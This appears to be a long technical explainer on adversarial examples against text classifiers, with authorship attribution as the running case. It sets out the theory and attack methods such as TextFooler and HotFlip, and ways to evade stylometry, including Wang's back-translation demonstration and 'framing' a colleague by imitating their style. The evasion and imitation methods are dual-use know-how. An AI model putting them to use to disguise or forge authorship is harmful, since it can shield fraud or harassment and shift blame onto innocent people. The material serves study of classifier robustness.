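# Adversarial examples against text classifiers, with authorship attribution as the test case

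## What an adversarial text example is and how authorship attribution works

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. For text, the limit is usually that the meaning stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give a very small one, a film review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Their classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018, which they used in a version trained to sort reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes into positive and negative. It labelled this review negative. With "films" in place of "film", it labelled the review positive. (The caption under the example has the two labels the other way round, but the flip is the same.)

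Classifiers that identify authors can fail in the same way. Authorship attribution means choosing a text's author from a set of candidates, usually by measuring style. Some writers have strong reasons to make it fail.

### From text to scores

A text classifier is a function that scores each possible label and returns the one with the highest score. Before scoring, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces the tokens with numbers.

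*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) uses two common ways of turning text into numbers. Its simplest classifier takes a "bag of words" as input. This is a row of zeros and ones with a place for every word in the vocabulary, where a one means that the word occurs in the text. The row doesn't record word order. Changing "film" to "films" turns one place off and another on, and nothing in the row shows that the two words are related. The paper's recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word, instead represents each word by an embedding, a list of 300 numbers. Embeddings are learned from a large collection of text so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The network combines the lists into one vector for the whole document and calculates the scores from that vector.

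An attack succeeds when it makes a wrong label score higher than the right one. In one example, the network scored a loan advertisement as 100% spam. After a handful of word replacements, such as "petition" for "application" and "recognized" for "accepted", it scored the same advertisement as 89% non-spam.

### The definition and the problem of distance

Let f be the classifier, x a text that f classifies correctly, y its correct label and x′ the edited text. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

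f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ γ,

where d measures the distance between the two texts and γ is the largest distance allowed. Kuleshov and colleagues let d stand for several distances at once, each with its own bound. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, turn the second condition round and require a minimum similarity, which comes to the same thing.

The definition comes from work on images, where d is easy to choose. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and d is the size of the difference between two grids. An attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. In text, the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, which a careful reader can see. An attacker also cannot move "film" a hundredth of the way towards "movie", because no word lies at that point. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) names sensitivity to tokenization as another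 difference, since one mistyped letter can make the software split a word into quite different pieces.

So researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between texts, and each measure captures only part of what they want. The crudest counts edits. Levenshtein distance, for instance, is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so "film" and "films" are 1 apart. But an edit count doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues replace "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", and that one-word change reverses the compliment.

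Sentence similarity comes closer. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how similar the texts are. Its weakness comes from how models learn these vectors. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that ordinary word embeddings put "fast" near "slow" and "east" near "west" because the words appear in the same contexts. Many attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to place synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

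To measure fluency separately, Kuleshov and colleagues train a language model on the same kind of text and require that |log P(x′) − log P(x)| stay below a bound, where P is the probability that the language model assigns to a text. An edited film review must therefore look about as much like a film review as the original did. A reader may still notice the edit. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sense of the line but no longer sounds like Shakespeare. No combination of these measures guarantees unchanged meaning, and researchers dispute how often published examples preserve it.

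### Goals, access and success

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier output any wrong label, and in a targeted attack, a particular wrong label. The two differ only when there are more than two labels. For example, AG News, a standard test collection, sorts articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology, so an untargeted attack on a sports story can succeed in three ways and a targeted attack in only one.

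How hard either is depends on what the attacker can see. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, distinguish four levels of access:

- **Parameters.** The attacker has the whole model and can calculate gradients, which show how quickly the score would change as each input number changes. This points straight to the influential words. Researchers call it a white-box attack.
- **Scores.** The attacker submits a text and reads the score for each label. A fall from 0.95 to 0.70 for the right label is no success yet, but it shows that the last edit helped.
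- **Labels only.** The attacker sees the winning label and nothing else, so most failed edits look equally useless.
- **No access.** The attacker makes random misspellings or paraphrases and hopes. Zang and colleagues describe the success rates of most such attacks as unsatisfactory.

Black-box attacks use only the classifier's outputs, whether scores or labels. They work by submitting texts to the classifier, and each submission is called a query. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack from 2020 that needed more than 2,000 queries on average for each adversarial example. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, needed fewer. Against BERT, it used an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. A classifier's owner who charges for queries, or notices a thousand near-identical submissions, can make either attack impractical.

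Papers commonly report an attack's results using two easily confused measures. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90, the success rate is 45/90, or 50%. The accuracy under attack is 45/100, or 45%, because the denominator includes the ten texts that were misclassified before the attack. A classifier that starts with only 50 correct labels and loses 5 of them would also have 45% accuracy under attack, but the attack's success rate would be only 10%.

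Published definitions are sometimes looser. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples, but this definition doesn't specify whether the total includes texts that the classifier already got wrong before the attack.

In 2019, the TextFooler attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. A year later, Morris and colleagues kept the same search procedure but tightened the limits on similarity and grammar, and the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A success rate therefore means little unless those limits are reported with it. The weakness has persisted since BERT, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still describes language models as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

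### Attribution, verification and the features of style

In authorship attribution, the labels are candidate authors. The classifier, called an attributor, learns from texts of known authorship and then scores each candidate for a new text. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, points out that this assumes the true author is among the candidates. If the true author is missing, a plain attributor will still rank one of the candidates first, even though none of them wrote the text.

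Authorship verification tests only whether two texts, or a text and a set of known writings, share an author, so it doesn't have to assume that the true author is among the suspects. An investigator with 17 suspects can run 17 comparisons and get "no" every time. Verification is still classification, with two labels instead of attribution's many, so the definition of an adversarial example applies to both.

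Both work only on certain texts. According to Wang, each candidate's known writings in English should total several thousand words, and the disputed text should have at least several hundred. The texts should be of similar genre, each should have a single author, and no editor should have thoroughly revised the disputed text.

The attributor's features come from stylometry, the measurement of writing style. The oldest reliable features are function words: articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and pronouns. They carry little meaning and appear in writing on any subject, whereas a word such as "war" mostly reveals the topic. There is no agreed list of function words, and as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) explains, many researchers take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a collection.

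Character n-grams are sequences of n characters. The word "whilst" contains the three-character sequences "whi", "hil", "ils" and "lst", and counting these across a document captures spelling, word endings and punctuation habits without grammatical analysis. In 2013, investigators compared the most common words and four-character sequences in *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, with those in other books by J. K. Rowling. Rowling later confirmed that she had written the novel. Syntactic features record sentence structure, such as how often certain parts of speech follow one another.

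Newer attributors learn their own features. Wang describes a 2021 experiment in which Zhu and Jurgens trained a neural network on text with the content words masked, so that it had to produce embeddings of style rather than subject. In a verification test on 64,248 Amazon users, the network reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.79. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) needs no training on labelled authors. It uses the probabilities that a large language model assigns to words to measure how well one text's style carries over to another. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) still uses hand-built features. It gives a language model lexical, syntactic and readability measurements,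 along with the model's own notes on meaning and style, before the model compares two articles.

### The Federalist Papers

The classic attribution problem concerns 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the pseudonym "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to support the proposed United States Constitution. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* gives the usual division: 51 essays by Hamilton, 14 by Madison, 5 by Jay, 3 joint and 12 in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. The early lists conflict. According to *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), the Benson list credits Hamilton with Nos. 49 to 53 and 55 to 58, while the Gideon list credits Madison with the same papers.

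The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace took up the dispute in a 1963 study and a 1964 book. Sentence length didn't help them tell the two men apart, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59, according to Time magazine. Small words were more useful. According to the book's contents list, Hamilton habitually wrote "while" and Madison "whilst". Time also reports that Hamilton used "upon" about three times in 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison.

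Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem to turn such rates into odds. In a simplified version of their calculation, a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains no "upon". At Hamilton's rate we would expect six, and at Madison's about a third of one. If the word fell at random at those rates, the chance of finding none would be e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or 0.72, for Madison. This one word gives odds of nearly 290 to 1 in Madison's favour, though realistic odds are lower because real words bunch together more than random placement would produce. If the counts of other words are independent, each multiplies the odds again.

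By the same arithmetic, each added "upon" multiplies the odds in favor of Hamilton by 18, so changing "on" to "upon" twice would multiply them by 324. That would cancel all the evidence for Madison from this word, though other words might still point to him.

Mosteller and Wallace attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison, and later analyses have mostly argued over details. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) grouped essays by their rates of 70 function words, without using the authors' names, and placed Nos. 55 and 62 in a cluster with 43 essays known to be Hamilton's. Mosteller and Wallace had already considered the evidence on No. 55 somewhat weak. The clustering result raises doubt about those two papers but doesn't settle who wrote either, because grouping essays by overall similarity is a different task from weighing two named candidates. Researchers can't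 check attributions of the disputed papers against a known answer, so they measure an attributor's accuracy on texts whose authors they already know.

### Who wants to defeat attribution

Hamilton and Madison wrote under a pseudonym for political reasons, and most people who hide their authorship today also fear consequences. Wang gives whistleblowers, activists and journalists as examples. A disposable email address or a private network connection hides where a message came from but leaves its wording available for attribution. Attribution also scales to some degree. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues picked the right author from 100,000 candidates more than 20% of the time.

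Wang bases an example on a real lawsuit. Machine Zone, a mobile game company, sued the anonymous writer of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and asked the courts to make Glassdoor identify the person. A trial court agreed, but an appellate court reversed the order. The company had its employees' emails and reports, so in principle it could have used stylometry instead. To imitate that situation, Wang took 17 writers with about 6,500 words each, held back one sample as the "anonymous" post and trained a standard classifier on function-word frequencies. The classifier ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. When Wang used translation software to translate the post into German and back into English, the true author dropped to third.

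This example tests one text against one simple classifier, and third place out of 17 would still leave the author on a short list of suspects. The translation also damaged some of the wording, turning "a one of a kind product" into "an asing product". But the author needed no access to the classifier and no skill at disguising their style.

Obfuscation changes a text so that it is no longer attributed to its author, and corresponds to an untargeted attack. Imitation, the targeted counterpart, changes the text so that it is attributed to a specific other person. A literary forger needs imitation, while fraudsters, writers of fake reviews and anonymous harassers may settle for obfuscation. Imitation can also harm a third party. For example, an employee could edit a leaked memo until an attributor classifies it as a colleague's, shifting suspicion onto that colleague. Wang calls this "framing".

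## Theory: why a few word changes can flip a text classifier

Consider an attributor that chooses between two authors, A and B. It has a weight for each word, adds up the weights of all the words in a text, and names A if the total is above zero and B if it is below. Suppose it gives "upon" a weight of +1.4, "on" −0.2, "while" +0.9 and "whilst" −1.1. (These are invented weights that keep the sums easy.)

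A 200-word text contains "upon" twice and "while" once, and the weights of its remaining words add up to −1.0. The score is 2 × 1.4 + 0.9 − 1.0 = +2.7, so the attributor assigns the text to A. Changing "while" to "whilst" removes 0.9 and adds −1.1, which leaves +0.7. Changing one "upon" to "on" as well lowers the score by a further 1.6 to −0.9, so the attributor assigns the text to B.

In a linear classifier like this one, a word swap always changes the score by the difference between two weights, whatever else the text contains. An attacker who knows the weights can list the swaps that preserve the meaning, make the ones that move the score furthest toward the other label first, and stop once the score crosses zero. If all the available swaps together can't move the score that far, this proves that no edit of this kind can flip the label for that text. In a neural network, the effect of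 a swap depends on the surrounding words, so the attacker has to search for a good combination.

A theory of adversarial text has to explain both reasons why two swaps were enough here: their effects added up, and words with nearly the same meaning had very different weights.

### Small shifts that add up

The adding up is the subject of an argument that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made about images. Let w be the list of weights, x the input and η the change to it. The new score is

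w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker may change each of the n inputs, here pixels, by at most ε. The most damaging attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score the same way. If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by εmn. The limit ε doesn't depend on the image's size, but n grows with it, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

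For example, with 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the aligned change moves the score by 10. If each pixel moved up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.1. This is why a classifier can work well on noisy inputs and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a neural network that classified handwritten digits, and it got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Training it on digits with random noise made little difference. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

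They also attacked a logistic regression model, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from blank to full ink raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits changed this much.

The effects of individual changes also add up in text, but the changes are visible because a writer has to alter whole words or characters. A large n also helps the writer because a longer text and a bigger vocabulary offer more possible swaps.

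Researchers dispute whether the linear explanation also accounts for the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought it did, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Many such networks divide their possible inputs into regions within which the output is exactly linear. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image classifiers and found that the two lie in different regions. The path from the image towards its attacked version was also less linear than a path in a random direction.

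That is good evidence against the linear explanation as a full account of deep networks, but it doesn't affect linear attributors, for which the sum is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues consider linear models worse off in one respect, because a deep network can at least represent a function that stays flat around each training example and changes in between, although ordinary training may not find it. A linear model can't represent one, since a weight that helps to separate two authors also responds to every edit.

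### Words that lean towards a label by chance

According to Kuleshov and colleagues, some of the weights reflect chance patterns in the training data. In a collection of reviews, "definitely" may happen to appear more often in the positive ones, even though reviewers in general use it equally in both kinds. A word with this kind of chance skew is a spurious token. If "certainly" isn't skewed the same way, an attacker can replace it with "definitely" and push a negative review towards the positive label. Any particular word is unlikely to be heavily skewed, but in a vocabulary of thousands, some words probably will be.

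Their model has two labels, 0 and 1, and D training texts, half with each label. It has V uninformative words, each with the same true probability p of occurring under either label. The classifier is Naive Bayes, a linear classifier that weights each word by comparing its frequencies under the two labels in training:

δ = log(p̂₁ / p̂₀),

where p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed frequencies. An uninformative word ought to get δ = 0. It counts as spurious if δ exceeds a threshold γ. (Here γ applies to weights and has nothing to do with the distance limit in the definition of an adversarial example.) The expected number of spurious tokens follows in five steps.

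1. Among N texts, the observed frequency p̂ varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N, as for any repeated yes-or-no event.
2. Close to p, the logarithm has a slope of 1/p. Taking logarithms therefore multiplies the variance by 1/p², which gives (1/N)(1/p − 1).
3. δ is the difference between two such logarithms, so their variances add. With N = D/2 texts for each label, the total is (4/D)(1/p − 1).
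4. If the counts are large enough, δ roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The chance that it exceeds γ is 1 − Φ(γ/σ), where σ is its standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.
5. Multiplying this chance by V gives the expected number of spurious tokens.

Proposition 1 in the paper gives a lower bound of the same form. The expected number is at least V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1). This variance is a quarter of the one in step 3, which comes from the paper's own proof. The bound still holds, because a smaller variance makes large accidents rarer, but it can be far too low.

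Suppose there are 20,000 training texts and 30,000 uninformative words, each occurring in one text in 1,000. Let γ be 0.5, so a word is spurious if it looks at least 65% more frequent under label 1. With the published variance, σ is 0.224 and each word has a 0.0126 chance of being spurious, which gives about 380 spurious words. With the variance in step 3, σ is 0.447 and about 3,950 words are spurious, more than one in eight. About the same number lean towards label 0.

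The raw counts make this less surprising. On average, ten texts with each label contain any given word, and a split of 13 to 7 is enough to make it spurious. (The example counts texts because 30,000 words can't each make up a thousandth of all the words written. The paper itself uses D for data points in the model and for words in the proof.)

Four times as many texts would reduce the 3,950 to about 380, and 16 times as many would leave almost none. But a real vocabulary has a long tail of rare words, and with 320,000 texts, words that occur in one text in 16,000 would cause the same problem that the more common words did before.

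### How many swaps it takes

Spurious tokens can flip a label only if they outweigh the real evidence. If a text has L words, a share r of them is informative, and each informative word adds at most η to the score of the right label, then the real evidence totals at most rLη. In a 200-word text with ten informative words worth up to 0.4 each, the total is at most 4.

Proposition 2 covers an attacker who adds words to the text. With probability 1 − ρ, the strongest of the V uninformative words has a weight of at least σΦ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A sufficient number of insertions is the real evidence divided by this weight, rounded up. With the smaller σ of 0.224, V = 30,000 and ρ = 0.05, the strongest word has a weight of at least 0.83, so five insertions are enough. The proof assumes that the next few strongest words have about the same weight as the strongest one.

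Readers may well notice five stray words at the end of a text. Proposition 3 therefore covers synonym swaps, which are closer to what a careful writer would do. Swapping one uninformative word for another moves the score by the difference between two chance weights. This difference is centred on zero and has variance 2σ². If the attacker makes T swaps, the label flips when each moves the score by more than rLη/T. A single synonym falls short with probability Φ(rLη/(√2·T·σ)). If each word has S synonyms, the probability that all of them fall short is

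φ = Φ(rLη/(√2·T·σ))^S.

(In the main text of the paper, the square root mistakenly covers T and σ too. The appendix has it right.) The text has (1 − r)L uninformative words, and each offers a good enough swap with probability 1 − φ. The attack succeeds if at least T of them do, so its probability of success is at least

Σ C(n, t)(1 − φ)^t φ^(n−t), summed from t = T to n, where n = (1 − r)L

and C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t words from n.

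If each of the 190 uninformative words in the 200-word example has three synonyms and σ stays at 0.224, five swaps succeed with a probability of at least 22%, six with 93% and seven with over 99%. The probability rises steeply because a larger T lowers the shift that each swap must produce, so many more words have a synonym that produces a large enough shift. If σ is 0.447 instead, three swaps are almost always enough.

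These figures overstate how easy the attack is, because much of any text consists of words like "the" and "of", which have no synonyms and are too common to have large weights by chance. If only 50 of the words had three synonyms each, the attacker would need ten swaps, still only 5% of the text, to succeed about nine times in ten.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true of real text. This matters less for Proposition 1 than one might expect, because expected numbers add up even when words tend to occur together. The formula also assumes that whether one text contains a word is independent of whether other texts do, which makes the estimate too low. If one reviewer writes eight of the reviews that contain "scrumptious", those reviews are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, so the word is more likely to be misleading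 by chance.

Proposition 3 depends more on independence. A word that occurs four times in a text gives the attacker four places to make a swap, but either all four are useful or none is. The probabilities in real texts will therefore rise less steeply with T than in the example.

The normal approximation is fairly accurate when the expected count is ten per label. Using exact probabilities for the two counts instead changes the estimate from about 3,950 to about 4,300. The approximation fails when the expected count is one, because one of the counts is often zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Practical classifiers avoid this problem by adding a small constant to every count, which also moves the weights of rare words towards zero and leaves fewer strong spurious tokens.

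The weakest assumption is that a trained classifier follows chance correlations. For Naive Bayes, this is true by construction, because δ is the weight. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that each spurious token raises the wrong label's score by at least γ, and cite their attack experiments as support. Accuracy falls in those experiments when the attacker swaps synonyms, but the same attack would exploit any other weakness, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from spurious tokens. A network that starts from pretrained embeddings has similar vectors for "certainly" and "definitely", which might keep their effects similar.

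The paper also describes a separate weakness in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. An attacker can exploit these numbers in much the same way as pixels. To test this, the researchers trained a network to recognise mouse gene sequences and disturbed its embeddings slightly during training. Its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%. Some of the original vulnerability therefore probably came from the embeddings, though this experiment used DNA and not text.

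### Why few texts per author should mean more fragility

A sentiment classifier may learn from hundreds of thousands of reviews, while an attributor often has only a few thousand words by each candidate. With N words by each of two authors, the variance of a word's chance weight is (2/N)(1/p − 1), where p is now that word's share of all words. This variance rises as N falls, so the formula predicts that an attributor with little text per author will be easier to fool.

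Wang had about 6,500 words for each of the 17 writers in the imitation of the Glassdoor case. With samples of that size, if two authors both use a word once in 1,000 words, there is about an 18% chance that it will be at least 65% more frequent in the second author's sample. The chance is about 6% for a word that both use three times in 1,000, and practically zero for a word as common as "the". With 65,000 words per author, the chance for the once-in-1,000 word falls from 18% to 0.2%.

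Stylometrists already prefer the most frequent words because they depend little on topic. These words should also carry fewer accidental weights, which is a second reason to prefer them. An attributor that uses thousands of rare words or character sequences should be more fragile, unless it shrinks their weights heavily. More candidates should also make attribution easier to evade, because someone who only wants to hide needs just one rival to score higher than the true author, and each rival's sample has its own chance patterns.

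These are deductions from the formula, and Kuleshov and colleagues didn't test authorship attribution. One could test them directly by training the same attributor on, say, 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 words per author, attacking the same texts under the same limits, and counting the swaps needed. If more training text didn't raise that number, spurious tokens would be a minor cause at most.

### Habits that are real and easy to edit

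Some weights would stay large however much training data was added. Madison habitually wrote "whilst", so more of his writing would only have made the word's weight more certain. Even so, a writer can easily replace it with "while".

The gene experiments suggest how much damage such features can do. The task was to tell real mouse gene segments from copies in which half the letters were random. One classifier was a Naive Bayes model that counted the 256 possible four-letter strings and was trained on 100,000 sequences. With so few features and so much data, Proposition 1 predicts far fewer than one spurious token, even with the larger variance. Yet swaps that left the resulting protein unchanged cut this model's accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7%, a drop that chance can hardly explain. The paper acknowledges that synonyms may also differ for real reasons. "Awfully", for instance, appears in both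 "awfully bad" and "awfully great deal".

A general theory of such features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who worked with images. A feature f is a function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

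E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

Here δ is a change to the input, not a word's weight. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the classifier on ordinary inputs but misleads it on attacked ones.

For the *Federalist* essays, let y be +1 for Madison and −1 for Hamilton, and let f measure how much a text prefers "whilst" to "while". The average of y·f is positive on the essays as published, but if an editor can swap the two words freely, the worst edits make it negative. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any feature that predicts the author, including this one.

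To show that image classifiers rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person. They took a picture of a dog, for example, changed it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole set, choosing the wrong labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

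One objection was that some visible "cat" features might have leaked into the altered dogs. A second version of the experiment largely answers this by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A network that learned the visible features would then do badly on normal pictures, but the network trained on this data still got 43.7% of them right.

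The researchers also built the opposite kind of training set, keeping only the features that an already robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced networks that resisted attacks reasonably well. Both results suggest that the data is a source of the vulnerability, and they make it hard to attribute the problem to a particular network design or training method.

Experiments could distinguish this account from the spurious-token account, because non-robust features predict well on new texts and spurious tokens don't. More training data should therefore make a classifier rely less on spurious tokens, but not on non-robust features. The two accounts also differ on transfer, the success of an edit against a classifier other than the one it was made for. Two attributors trained on different books by the same authors would both learn an author's preference for "whilst", but they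 would share few spurious tokens. An edit that fooled both would probably have exploited a real habit of the author.

The transfer results of Kuleshov and colleagues can't separate the two causes, because all their classifiers learned from the same Yelp reviews and could have picked up the same accidental patterns. Transfer was also only moderate. For images, Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures, as their theory predicts.

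Later papers have narrowed the theory. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which don't use them. Ilyas and his co-authors had already accepted that such bugs exist, citing attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that didn't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Non-robust features therefore cause some adversarial images, but not all.

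All these experiments used images. One could run a similar experiment on text by swapping synonyms until a classifier picks the wrong author, labelling each edited text with that author, and training a new classifier on the edited texts. If the new classifier could then identify who wrote unedited texts, the swaps would have carried real stylistic evidence.

Even without that experiment, the theory fits attribution unusually well. In a simplified mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the distance measure a classifier learns from data and the one that limits the attacker. An attribution classifier measures differences in wording, while text attackers are usually limited in how much they can change the meaning. Replacing "while" with "whilst" is a large change by the classifier's measure but barely alters the meaning.

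### Overlapping features inside a network

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature such as "this text is in French" as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than 100 features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

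Overlap causes interference. Let h be the layer's list of numbers, a_i the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature j gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i(v_j·v_i), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can increase it by slightly raising many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for j rises by 0.5, even though the attacker hasn't changed j itself. Small changes add up here as they do in Goodfellow's sum, but across features inside the network instead of pixels.

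Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was absent. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition, so vulnerability and superposition seem to affect each other.

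Gorton and Lewis had weaker evidence for ResNet18, a real image classifier, because nobody can adjust its superposition directly. They relied on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant versions more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better reconstruction.

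Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for the mechanism in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks with a narrow layer, in one case with 90 classes sharing 30 dimensions, and used the overlaps between feature directions to predict which input change would do the most damage. Attacks found by following gradients closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. The theory also accounted for the transfer of attacks between networks. As the feature arrangements of independently trained networks became more similar, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. Shi and colleagues report that all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the layer was wide enough to keep the directions perpendicular.

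In larger image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found attack patterns that correlated with the overlaps between classes. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The two-author attributor at the start shows that it isn't necessary, since two word swaps flip that classifier even though it stores every word's weight separately, with no overlap.

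Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training image classifiers against attacks doesn't always reduce superposition. Such training should always reduce it if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability in larger networks. They estimated how many features the classifiers used before and after training. The number rose to as much as double on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with spare capacity tended to add features, and those with little tended to drop them. These counts also come from sparse autoencoders and depend on how the researchers set them up, so they don't refute the toy-model results. But they are evidence against superposition as a universal cause, and Shi and colleagues consider its importance in ordinary deep networks unresolved.

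Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this explanation to the one based on fragile features. His toy networks had to store 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Training against attacks made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of the four settings. Perhaps networks become crowded partly because they store fragile features, and dropping these leaves more room for the rest. However, the clean split partly reflects the design, because the weak features were only a thirtieth as strong as the others and an attack could easily overwhelm them.

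For text, the evidence is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a language model, represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers but selects from more than 128,000 tokens, so overlap is unavoidable. Bereska and colleagues counted features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but attacked only image classifiers. A neural attributor that uses a few hundred numbers to describe style and separate thousands of authors would have the same kind of overlap. If interference matters for text, widening the attributor's layers should make it harder to fool, even with the same training texts and authors.

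## Attack experiments on ordinary text classifiers

The theory explains why a few edits may be enough to flip a text's label, but an attacker still has to find them. Researchers have written many programs to do this, and each one combines four choices. The goal is either any wrong label or a particular one. The allowed edits may change characters, words or whole sentences. The constraints rule out edits that change the text too much, for instance by requiring a minimum sentence similarity. The search determines which of the remaining edits the program tries, and in what order. An attack that succeeds more often than another may have a better search or merely looser constraints.

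The most common edits are typos and synonyms. Many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat a misspelled word as unknown, so a typo mostly removes evidence. Replacing the word with a synonym can also add evidence for the wrong label. In the two-author attributor of the previous section, misspelling "while" removes its weight of 0.9, whereas changing it to "whilst" lowers the score by 2.0. Readers can usually recognize a misspelled word, so typos rarely change the meaning, but a spelling checker can correct many of them.

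### HotFlip: estimating every edit at once

HotFlip, a white-box attack that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, mainly changes single characters. For each position in the text, the classifier's input has a row of 0s with a single 1 marking the character there. The attack also uses the loss L, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls.

1. The program runs the classifier once forwards and once backwards to calculate the gradient of L. For each position i and character c, this gives a number g_i(c), the rate at which L would rise if the entry for c increased.
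2. Replacing character a with b turns a's entry from one to zero and b's from zero to one. The estimated change in L is therefore g_i(b) − g_i(a).
3. The program makes the flip with the highest estimate and starts again, until the label changes. It can also keep several of the best partly edited texts at each step instead of only one, which is known as beam search.

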